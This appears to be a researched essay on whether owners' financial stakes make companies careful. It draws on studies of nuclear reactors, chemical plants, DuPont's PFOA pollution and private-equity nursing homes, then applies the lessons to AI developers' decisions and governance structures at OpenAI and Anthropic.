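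Wanting to avoid shutdowns gives a nuclear plant's owner no reason to buy a device that would help only in a meltdown. But many precautions, such as keeping a cooling pump well maintained, prevent both small and large failures.

Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and so assumes that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a large one. Hausman also warns that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that the result depends on a strong regulator that can close a plant it considers unsafe. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because few future profits are left to protect.

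*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) later weakened this finding by correcting several problems in the data and methods of studies that count unplanned emergency shutdowns. After the corrections, the improvement at the sold reactors was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The corrections apply only to the shutdown counts, not to Hausman's figures on fires or radiation, and they do not support the critics' original prediction. The evidence suggests that selling the reactors to profit-seeking owners did not make them less safe and may have made them somewhat safer.

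Owners' profits were one influence on safety. Wolak and Taylor also give some of the credit to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit that the industry pays to inspect its plants. It monitors reactors closely and gives operators strong incentives to reduce risk. Because it inspects both sold and unsold reactors, it probably cannot explain why the sold ones improved more, but it may help explain why safety held up across the industry. Each owner has a reason to want the others inspected, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

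### Chemical plants whose parents no longer had to pay

A company can limit its losses further by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary cannot pay its bills, the parent normally loses only the subsidiary. In 1998 the US Supreme Court strengthened this protection for some polluters. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) measured the effect of that ruling.

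US law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before 1998, some regional appeals courts made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself. An average clean-up costs $43 million. If a subsidiary worth $20 million left such a site, a parent in one of those regions might have had to pay the full $43 million before the ruling. Afterwards, it could let the subsidiary go bankrupt and lose only $20 million.

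Akey and Appel studied 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions whose courts had already taken the narrower view. They made this comparison between plants with the same parent and between plants using the same chemicals, so an industry-wide change or a new policy at head office would not explain the result. Over the next five years, the plants that gained protection put 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground.

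They made 15 to 17 per cent fewer of the changes to equipment and production methods that reduce pollution, and they did not produce more goods. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already short of money, where the parent was most likely to benefit from the new protection. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose with share-price volatility, as it does for executives with many options. Investors seem to have recognised the value of the protection, because shares in the parents most exposed to the issue rose by about 1 per cent around the court hearing.

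This study isolates the effect of limited liability more clearly than any other here, because the owners, plants and chemicals stayed the same and only how much the owners could lose changed. The effect was moderate. Most of the pollution control continued, presumably because regulations, neighbours and the subsidiary's own money still gave the parent some reason to pay for it.

### DuPont and a 33-year delay

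A company may also escape most of the cost of a harm because it doesn't have to pay until much later. The chemical company DuPont used a toxic substance called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. In 1984 its staff quietly tested tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it. The company already knew that PFOA built up in human blood and did not break down in the environment. Its executives met to decide whether to stop using PFOA or burn the waste in an incinerator, but they did neither and doubled production.

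Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out what each choice was worth in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of an incinerator, including running it | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby | At least $369 million |
| A $1 billion penalty paid in 2017 | $100 million |

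The incinerator would have prevented harm worth about twenty times its cost, so buying it was clearly in the public interest. Shareholders had to weigh spending $18.8 million now against the chance of a penalty that, discounted over 33 years, was worth only $100 million. For them, the incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of the penalty was at least 19 per cent. Shapira and Zingales cannot tell what chance the executives had in mind, but they find it hard to believe it was that high, because the truth came out only through several unlikely events.

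DuPont's leaders had a financial stake in the company. Most of the directors belonged to a bonus plan tied to its earnings, and the executives together held about 1.5 million options. These rewards depended on profits in the 1980s and 1990s. By the time PFOA made the news, the people from the 1984 meeting had died or retired, or were not mentioned in the coverage.

The company took more care of its own workers. After doctors found birth defects in two of seven babies whose mothers had worked with PFOA, DuPont moved women out of that unit. It had also set strict exposure limits for employees, but the record of the 1984 meeting contains no limit for the neighbours. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear of a bad reputation works when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when it is delayed, dispersed and only probable.

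The documents record real uncertainty about how dangerous PFOA was, and they do not show that anyone consciously chose to poison people. DuPont chose not to pay for the research that might have resolved that uncertainty. One case cannot establish how often companies behave this way. Shapira and Zingales picked DuPont because it was rich, respected and known for long-term thinking, and so seemed one of the companies least likely to behave that way.

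### Nursing homes that patients rarely leave

Customers can punish a careless business by leaving if they notice the carelessness and have somewhere else to go. Nursing home patients often meet neither condition, because many are too ill to judge their care and most go to a home near where they live. The government pays about 75 per cent of the average US nursing home's revenue.

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and heavy borrowing, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when such firms bought nursing homes. Its data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. Nearly all the owners compared were therefore seeking a profit, but the private equity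 firms had stronger incentives to make one quickly.

A before-and-after comparison suggests that deaths during a stay or in the following 90 days rose by about 2 per cent. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after the sale, which would make any decline in care look smaller than it was. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how close they lived to a private equity home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, so those who live close to a private equity home are more likely to go there, whatever their health. On this comparison, going to such a home raised the death rate by 11 per cent. The ordinary rate was roughly 15 in 100, so this means between one and two more deaths for every 100 patients.

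The homes reduced the time nursing assistants spent with each patient by 3 per cent. Assistants help patients move about and keep them clean, and after the sales more patients lost mobility or reported worse pain. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle medical treatment, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before the sales. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, and they paid more in rent and in fees to their new owners.

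Other research has been less critical. Huang and Bowblis found little sign of worse care after private equity firms bought five chains in Ohio, though they did not examine deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that homes owned by private equity firms increased nursing where they faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not. Two studies of the Covid-19 pandemic found that these homes did at least as well as others. Gupta and colleagues point out that private equity firms chose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to the homes they passed over.

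The finding about competition fits the evidence from the reactors. An owner who loses income when quality falls has much more reason to maintain it than one whose patients and payments arrive regardless. Quality declined most in nursing homes that drew more of their revenue from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people.

### Where the three conditions held

The table applies the three conditions for a careful owner to the people who controlled the firms in each study.

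| Who was in charge | Did the loss fall on them? | Could they prevent it? | Could they escape it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England bankers who married before the new laws | Yes, including their wives' property | Yes | Not easily | Less risky lending |
| New owners of nuclear reactors | Yes for shutdowns, only partly for a meltdown | Yes | Not easily | Safety no worse, perhaps better |
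| US bank chiefs in 2006 | Yes for their own shares, no for other people's losses | Only if they saw it coming | Yes, but they kept most of their shares | No safer, perhaps worse |
| Parents of chemical companies after 1998 | Only up to the subsidiary's value | Yes | Yes, through bankruptcy | 5 to 9 per cent more ground pollution |
| DuPont's leaders in 1984 | Hardly at all | Yes, cheaply | Yes, by retiring or selling | Decades more pollution |
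| Private equity owners of nursing homes | Only a little | Yes, with more staff | Yes, by reselling | 11 per cent more deaths |

Almost everyone in the table could have prevented the harm, so that condition does little to distinguish the good results from the bad. The other two conditions distinguish them much better. Owners who bore the loss and could not easily escape it took as much care or more, while more people got hurt where owners could leave the loss to somebody else. Profit-seeking alone does not explain the difference, since the reactor owners wanted profits as much as the private equity firms did.

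The bank chiefs fit the pattern less well. They personally bore huge losses and did not sell in time, yet their banks did not perform better as a result. Their case suggests that being able to prevent a loss should include being able to recognise it. A reactor owner learns from every small breakdown, but a bank that takes on too much mortgage risk can report record profits until the year it fails.

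### How far this applies to AI developers

Like the owner of a nuclear reactor, a company that rents out an AI model loses income as soon as a malfunction forces a shutdown. It has good reason to prevent failures that would make customers stop using the model or a regulator shut it down, but less reason to prevent harms that leave the model running, such as a paying user defrauding a stranger. For each type of harm, an official can ask whether and how soon it would interrupt the developer's income.

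The comparison is weakest for catastrophes. None of these studies measured how owners' stakes affect an event that has hardly ever happened. The reactor studies could count small malfunctions and assume that they indicate the risk of a large one. That assumption may fail for AI if a more capable model can cause kinds of harm that earlier models showed no sign of. For example, fewer errors in a chatbot's legal advice would be very weak evidence about whether the next model could help someone make a weapon.

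There are also too few developers for a clean record to prove much. Five developers operating for ten years would have 50 years of experience between them. If each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, which almost anyone would consider intolerable, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. A hundred reactors provide 1,000 years of experience in a decade, which would almost certainly expose a risk that high, but probably not a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor.

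Researchers also cannot easily isolate the effect of a stake when there are so few companies. Akey and Appel could compare thousands of plants on each side of a legal change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ in their owners, products, founders and safety methods, so if one had fewer accidents, nobody could say which difference was responsible. Better evidence may come from the much larger number of businesses that use AI models, if some states make those businesses liable for accidents and others do not.

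Harm from AI could be easier or harder to trace to a developer than harm from PFOA was to trace to DuPont, depending on the kind of harm. When a model breaks into a company's computers, the developer may have a record of which model did it and at what minute, and the victim may find out within days. But if several models helped to spread a false rumour, or each gave a criminal one piece of a dangerous plan, there may be no evidence comparable to a chemical in the blood to connect the damage to one developer. Even though PFOA came from a known plant and stayed in people's bodies for years, DuPont's shareholders did not face a large bill until 2017.

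## Checking what AI developers did when money and caution pulled apart

There are too few AI developers for an official to measure the effect of a stake statistically, but the official can still examine individual decisions in which profit conflicted with caution. For each decision, it helps to ask who stood to gain or lose, what each of them wanted at the time, who prevailed, and what else could explain the result.

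Other explanations for a company's caution can greatly change what an official should conclude from it. Suppose the official thinks the company's founders are equally likely to care about safety or only about money, and the company then holds back a profitable model. If founders who care about safety would do this 80 per cent of the time and purely commercial founders 10 per cent of the time, the official should be 89 per cent sure that the founders care about safety. But if the publicity made holding back good business, commercial founders might do it 60 per cent of the time, and the official should be only 57 per cent sure.

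A document's intended reader matters too. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors would like to read that, while job applicants might like to see that willingness emphasized.

### Microsoft's test in India, 2022

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft later told the British government that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. The users did not know, and OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*.

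Futurism reported that some testers were complaining about Microsoft's Bing chatbot by late November. OpenAI warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Business Today (2023). Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023 anyway. Its answers included insults and falsehoods until Microsoft restricted them.

Microsoft had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI by the time of the test, but its position in search probably mattered more. Bing had about 3 per cent of the world market, so Microsoft had little search business to lose if its chatbot was rude, and could win a lot from Google if it was good. Google had much more to lose. It had not widely released its own chatbot, LaMDA, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that the risk to its reputation required more caution than a start-up needed. Google's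 large stake in search made it careful only until a rival threatened that business, and it announced its own public chatbot the day before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing.

Microsoft may have skipped the review for reasons other than money. Engineers often run a small test to find faults before a large release, and the team may not have realised that this one needed approval. In 2024 Microsoft told *The New York Times* that the Indian test had not used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had, so confusion inside the company is at least plausible. OpenAI's advice may not have been purely cautious either, since Bing would compete with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The case is good evidence that the joint board could not stop a partner that had its own users and machines, but weaker evidence that money was the reason Microsoft went ahead.

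### The dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023

Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI's independent directors learned about the Indian test from an employee who stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three of the four had no shares in OpenAI, and Altman had none directly.

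OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value that spring. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft if the board did not resign. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire them all and match their pay, so carrying out the threat would have cost them less than it seemed.

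The share sale gave employees a strong reason to sign, but they had others. The directors had told them almost nothing about why Altman had to go, many employees admired him, and anyone who refused to sign would have had to explain it to colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it. He later testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Because nearly everybody signed, an official cannot tell from the number of signatures whether people with more shares were keener to sign, and would need to know how many shares each person held and when they signed.

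It is also unclear how far the directors were defending caution. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the directors' reasons, they lost to people who had no votes, and scholars have since used that result to argue about how to design boards.

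### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Employees' shares also gave OpenAI a way to keep them quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI could exclude former employees from its organised share sales, which were almost the only way to cash out a stake in the private company.

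Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left the company. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Few people would do the same. An employee with $2 million in vested equity who warns the public of a danger may help millions of people a little, but would bear the $2 million loss alone.

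Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed because he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from their promises.

If a company has never carried out a threat, the threat may be harmless, or it may be so effective that hardly anyone has tested it. US employers often ask departing staff not to criticise them, so careless legal drafting might explain part of the agreement. But employers usually offer new money in return, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away what people already had. OpenAI backed down quickly, which suggests that it cared about its reputation with current staff and recruits. The case also weakens other evidence about OpenAI, because former employees who saw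 something worrying before May 2024 had a strong financial reason not to describe it.

### The founders' motives in *Musk v. OpenAI*, 2026

A lawsuit can produce better evidence of motive than an interview because it forces people to hand over what they wrote at the time. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a charity and then attaching a business to it (The Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's non-profit (Ruwitch, 2026).

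The evidence included emails, text messages and diary entries. In 2017 Brockman asked in his diary what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be wrong to turn the charity into a company without Musk. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context. Its own evidence suggested that Musk had financial motives too. According to OpenAI, in 2017 he demanded a majority of the shares in a proposed for-profit company and the post of chief executive, and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. By the time of the trial he also owned a competitor.

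On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, as Fortune explained, but the judge accepted it and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity for money, and the verdict does not clear them of doing so.

The diary shows that at least one founder was thinking about a personal fortune while the founders discussed OpenAI's future structure. It does not prove that hope of a fortune affected his choice. OpenAI also needed far more money for computing than donors were offering, and a founder with no interest in wealth might have proposed a for-profit company for that reason alone.

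### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

In early 2026 the US defence department wanted AI developers to permit all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department gave it until 27 February to agree. The day before the deadline, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). On 4 March the department confirmed that it had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars military contractors from using its products in their defence work.

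Anthropic's contract with the department was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, according to Mathews (2026) in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. But Anthropic also risked losing other customers, because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that contractors would have to stop using Claude in every part of their business. Business customers brought in about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $19 billion a year, so losing a tenth of that business would have cost it about $1.5 billion a year. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation applied much more narrowly than Hegseth had suggested.

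The investors disagreed about what to do. Of the six Mathews spoke to, Jacques Tohme of Amerocap did not agree with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected a net benefit and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if there wasn't one. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that other investors assured Anthropic of their support but wanted it to find a solution, and that some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials. One person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem."

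*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with Hegseth. Investors' silence is hard to interpret, though, because one investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence.

Amodei did not back down, and his refusal soon brought commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic gained a record number of new users in a day. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could no longer back down without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance. By then, concern for his reputation may have been enough to stop him from changing course. But he could not have been sure of public support or new customers when he first refused, so that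 refusal is better evidence of conviction than anything he did after the public had approved.

A costly refusal may still be against the public interest. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds, another of the investors Mathews interviewed, pointed out that America's adversaries are pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. OpenAI signed its own deal with the department that week and said it had kept the same limits. If it did, a more diplomatic founder might have protected the public just as well at less cost.

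The courts have not settled the matter. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority reasoned that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions (quoted in ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

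### Meta's settlement over children's safety, 2026

Meta's record on children is a useful test because few people have ever had as much money and control in one company as Mark Zuckerberg has there. The case concerns social media, however, not AI models. State attorneys general accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook features that encouraged compulsive use among children and teenagers. A Massachusetts lawsuit revealed that in 2020 Zuckerberg rejected a proposal to ban camera filters that imitate plastic surgery. Several senior colleagues supported the ban because they feared the filters would harm girls. Zuckerberg answered that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm.

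On 26 August 2026, with a trial under way, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, bringing the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied all wrongdoing (Scientific American, 2026). New Mexico was not part of the deal, having won about $942 million from Meta in court, according to Fortune.

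Meta is certain to owe only $12.19 billion of the $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). That is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of the shares, so he would bear about $160 million a year. Newsday (2026) reported that Meta's shares closed up about 1 per cent on the day, so investors had probably feared worse.

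Meta will owe the other $4.9 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. It has also agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and block its apps at night by default, and has called on TikTok and YouTube to do the same. "We cannot do it alone," Meta (2026) wrote, and AI developers have made a similar argument about slowing down. Meta is presumably worried about losing teenagers to its rivals, since it agreed to pay billions more if they face the same limits.

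Zuckerberg's stake gave him a strong reason to keep teenagers on the apps, since their attention earns advertising revenue and any harm falls mainly on them. But the case cannot isolate the effect of his stake, because Snapchat and YouTube, which face similar lawsuits, also belong to companies whose founders control the votes. Researchers also still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, so he may have sincerely doubted the danger. The case does show that a founder's enormous stake and secure control don't guarantee that a company will stay out of serious trouble over its treatment of children.

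### A model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and decided not to put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, explains in a footnote that the company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

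The decision went against Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic told investors that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic also gave up part of its technical lead, according to Amodei.

Critics suspected that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were a marketing campaign. Two months later Anthropic released Fable, a version of the model with safeguards. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that the company's valuation had leapt after the warnings, and that a supposedly dangerous model was now available to anyone who could pay. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathized with people who see such announcements as scaremongering to win customers. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s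 unreleased AI model* reported that outside security experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, but that some doubted the most alarming claims.

Anthropic may have had other commercial reasons. It was short of computing power, so it might have struggled to serve a large and expensive model to everyone. The organisations that received early access included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, several of which were Anthropic's shareholders or suppliers. If criminals had used the model for a wave of attacks, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and lost customers.

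Anthropic's next step helps separate these explanations. Fable blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released the same underlying model without some of those blocks, as Mythos 5, but only to a few trusted partners. If it had wanted only publicity, it could have dropped the restrictions once the headlines faded. The continued limits are consistent with a real concern about misuse, but also with a fear of lawsuits.

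In an earlier case, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the business. Claude followed in March 2023. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about the delay, so it could not have improved the company's public image at the time. However, this explanation comes from Anthropic, which was then a small company with limited computing power and perhaps an unfinished product, and those constraints could also explain the delay.

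Reputation probably explains part of the Mythos decision, but the decision still counts as evidence. A company's reputation is an asset, and an owner who protects it is behaving as the old argument predicts. This motive weakens when nobody is watching, so an official should also look at less visible decisions. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them. It expects the percentage to fall as enforcement improves, and an official could check this each year.

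### How these decisions became public

Leaks and lawsuits exposed most of the embarrassing decisions, while the developer itself announced or later described its acts of restraint.

| Decision | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's test in India | Complaints on a help forum, then insiders who spoke to reporters |
| Dismissal of Altman | OpenAI's announcement, then leaks and sworn testimony |
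| OpenAI's exit agreements | Former employees and leaked documents |
| Brockman's thoughts about a fortune | Musk's lawsuit |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Statements from both sides |
| Zuckerberg's decision on filters | A state's lawsuit |
| Anthropic's delays of Claude and Mythos | Anthropic |

Uneven disclosure can badly distort the public's picture of how developers behave. Suppose developers made 100 difficult decisions, 80 careful and 20 careless. If the public learned of half the careless decisions and one in twenty of the careful ones, it would know of ten careless decisions and four careful ones, and might conclude that developers are usually careless. If companies instead publicised half their careful decisions and hid all but one of the careless ones, the public would know of 40 careful decisions and only one careless decision.

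Restraint is especially easy to miss. An engineer who persuades a colleague to drop a risky feature may leave behind only a deleted file, and a company may stay quiet about an abandoned model to avoid helping its rivals. Most of the AI cases here also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which journalists and courts have examined unusually closely. Google and Meta, whose businesses are much larger, can postpone an AI model without any outsider noticing.

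A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that a large stake always makes an owner careful or that owners never accept a cost for safety, but they cannot show how often a stake makes owners careful or how often owners accept such a cost. An official who can demand documents could learn more by asking every developer for a dated list of the models it delayed, restricted or abandoned, with the reasons, the expected cost and the names of anyone who objected. Developers should record each decision before they know how it turned out, so that they cannot adjust the reasons afterwards.

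## Deciding whether to give control to people with no stake

The people who campaigned to bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 mostly owned part of the company or hoped to, and they defeated four directors, three of whom owned none of it. Fire insurers worried that someone with no financial interest in a building would let it burn. The designers of OpenAI and Anthropic worried instead that people with a large stake in an AI company would let it harm others, so they gave power to people, such as those three directors, who gain nothing from its profits.

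In the invented release case, the owners expected to gain $30 billion and lose $15 billion, so they had a financial reason to go ahead. A disinterested director gains and loses nothing, and so has no financial reason to release the model, hold it back, or work hard on the question. The decision then depends on what the director knows and cares about, and on how much pressure the director can withstand.

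### OpenAI's capped returns, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, but donations did not cover the computing it wanted. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and put the non-profit's board in charge of it. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as how much to pay out to investors.

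OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, according to Weiss, and the non-profit would get everything above that. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit $500 million. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps.

A director who owns no part of a developer can still gain from what it buys. The rule about directors' stakes covered only stakes in OpenAI. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had an interest, including the fusion company Helion and the online forum Reddit.

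Investors eventually wanted the caps removed, and they made a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 conditional on OpenAI doing this and changing its structure within two years. OpenAI proposed giving the non-profit a large shareholding instead of control. In April 2025 an open letter called *Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. They had a say because they supervise charities. OpenAI revised the plan to keep the non-profit in control, and in October 2025 investors and staff received ordinary shares.

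### The terms of October 2025

The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on terms that OpenAI accepted. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors and veto major transactions. According to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security. On other matters, they may still put the mission ahead of profit.

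The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can demand extra precautions or halt a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

The committee's power is easier to use than the one the directors used in 2023, when dismissing the chief executive put the whole company and the value of everybody's shares at risk. Delaying one model by a month leaves the chief executive and the staff in place and gives them much less reason to revolt.

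But the OpenAI Foundation's directors are not very independent of the company they oversee, since all but one also sit on its board. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports Fried's claim that Altman selected the current board. If OpenAI's structure makes a stock-market listing difficult, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

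The Foundation also has a stake, even if its directors do not. It received 26 per cent of OpenAI in 2025, so a release that added $30 billion to the company's value would make the Foundation $7.8 billion richer, and its directors could spend that money on curing diseases. People who would never take a bribe for themselves may still find it hard to turn down money for that purpose.

### Why Anthropic created its Trust

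Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds no such stake. Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter. They first made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which allows directors to weigh the public's interests against shareholders'. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that this gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". It made it harder for shareholders to sue the board for putting safety first, but the public had no obvious way to sue if the board failed to do so.

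McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, are harsher about public benefit corporations, arguing that such a company can use the public as a pretext while pursuing profit because its legal form doesn't change who chooses the directors. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to change that. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, presents the Trust as a supplement to the benefit corporation. The legal form permits directors to consider the public, and the Trust picks directors who are likely to do so.

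Amodei gave TIME an economic reason for the arrangement. Markets handle many things well, he said, but AI creates risks for outsiders, such as models that act on their own and threats to national security. Israel gave a more practical reason, which was that the founders did not want anyone to force them to launch a model they were unsure about. A company earns more if it is first to market with the best model, but extra testing makes it more confident that a launch is safe.

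Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted the trustees to have no financial interest in it, because it expected some of its decisions to have consequences far beyond Anthropic. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

The Trust gained its power over the board in stages and was slow to use it. In May 2024 it elected one of five directors, and TIME reported that it would be entitled to elect three by that November. Anthropic did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until April 2026, about seventeen months after that date.

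### Whether outsiders can stand up to insiders

Weiss doubts that guardians like these can protect the public, even if that is all they want. Suppose a safety feature would make a start-up's new product worth 10 units more to society. The start-up's main investor cares only about profit and threatens to stop funding the company unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the guardian refuses, the company closes and society gets nothing.

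| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | Guardian's choice if free | Guardian's choice under threat | Cost of the threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian rightly gives in, because an imperfect product is better for society than none. A guardian would hold out only if it cared only about avoiding risk, and such a guardian would also deny people many useful products.

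The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. An investor who closes the company loses money too, so a guardian with a reputation for refusing might never receive such a threat. The example also fits a start-up about to run out of cash. Anthropic already had ample cash and credit before its listing, which raised about $79 billion more. Its investors have little left to withhold, so the people with leverage over its trustees are now the staff and the companies that supply its computing power.

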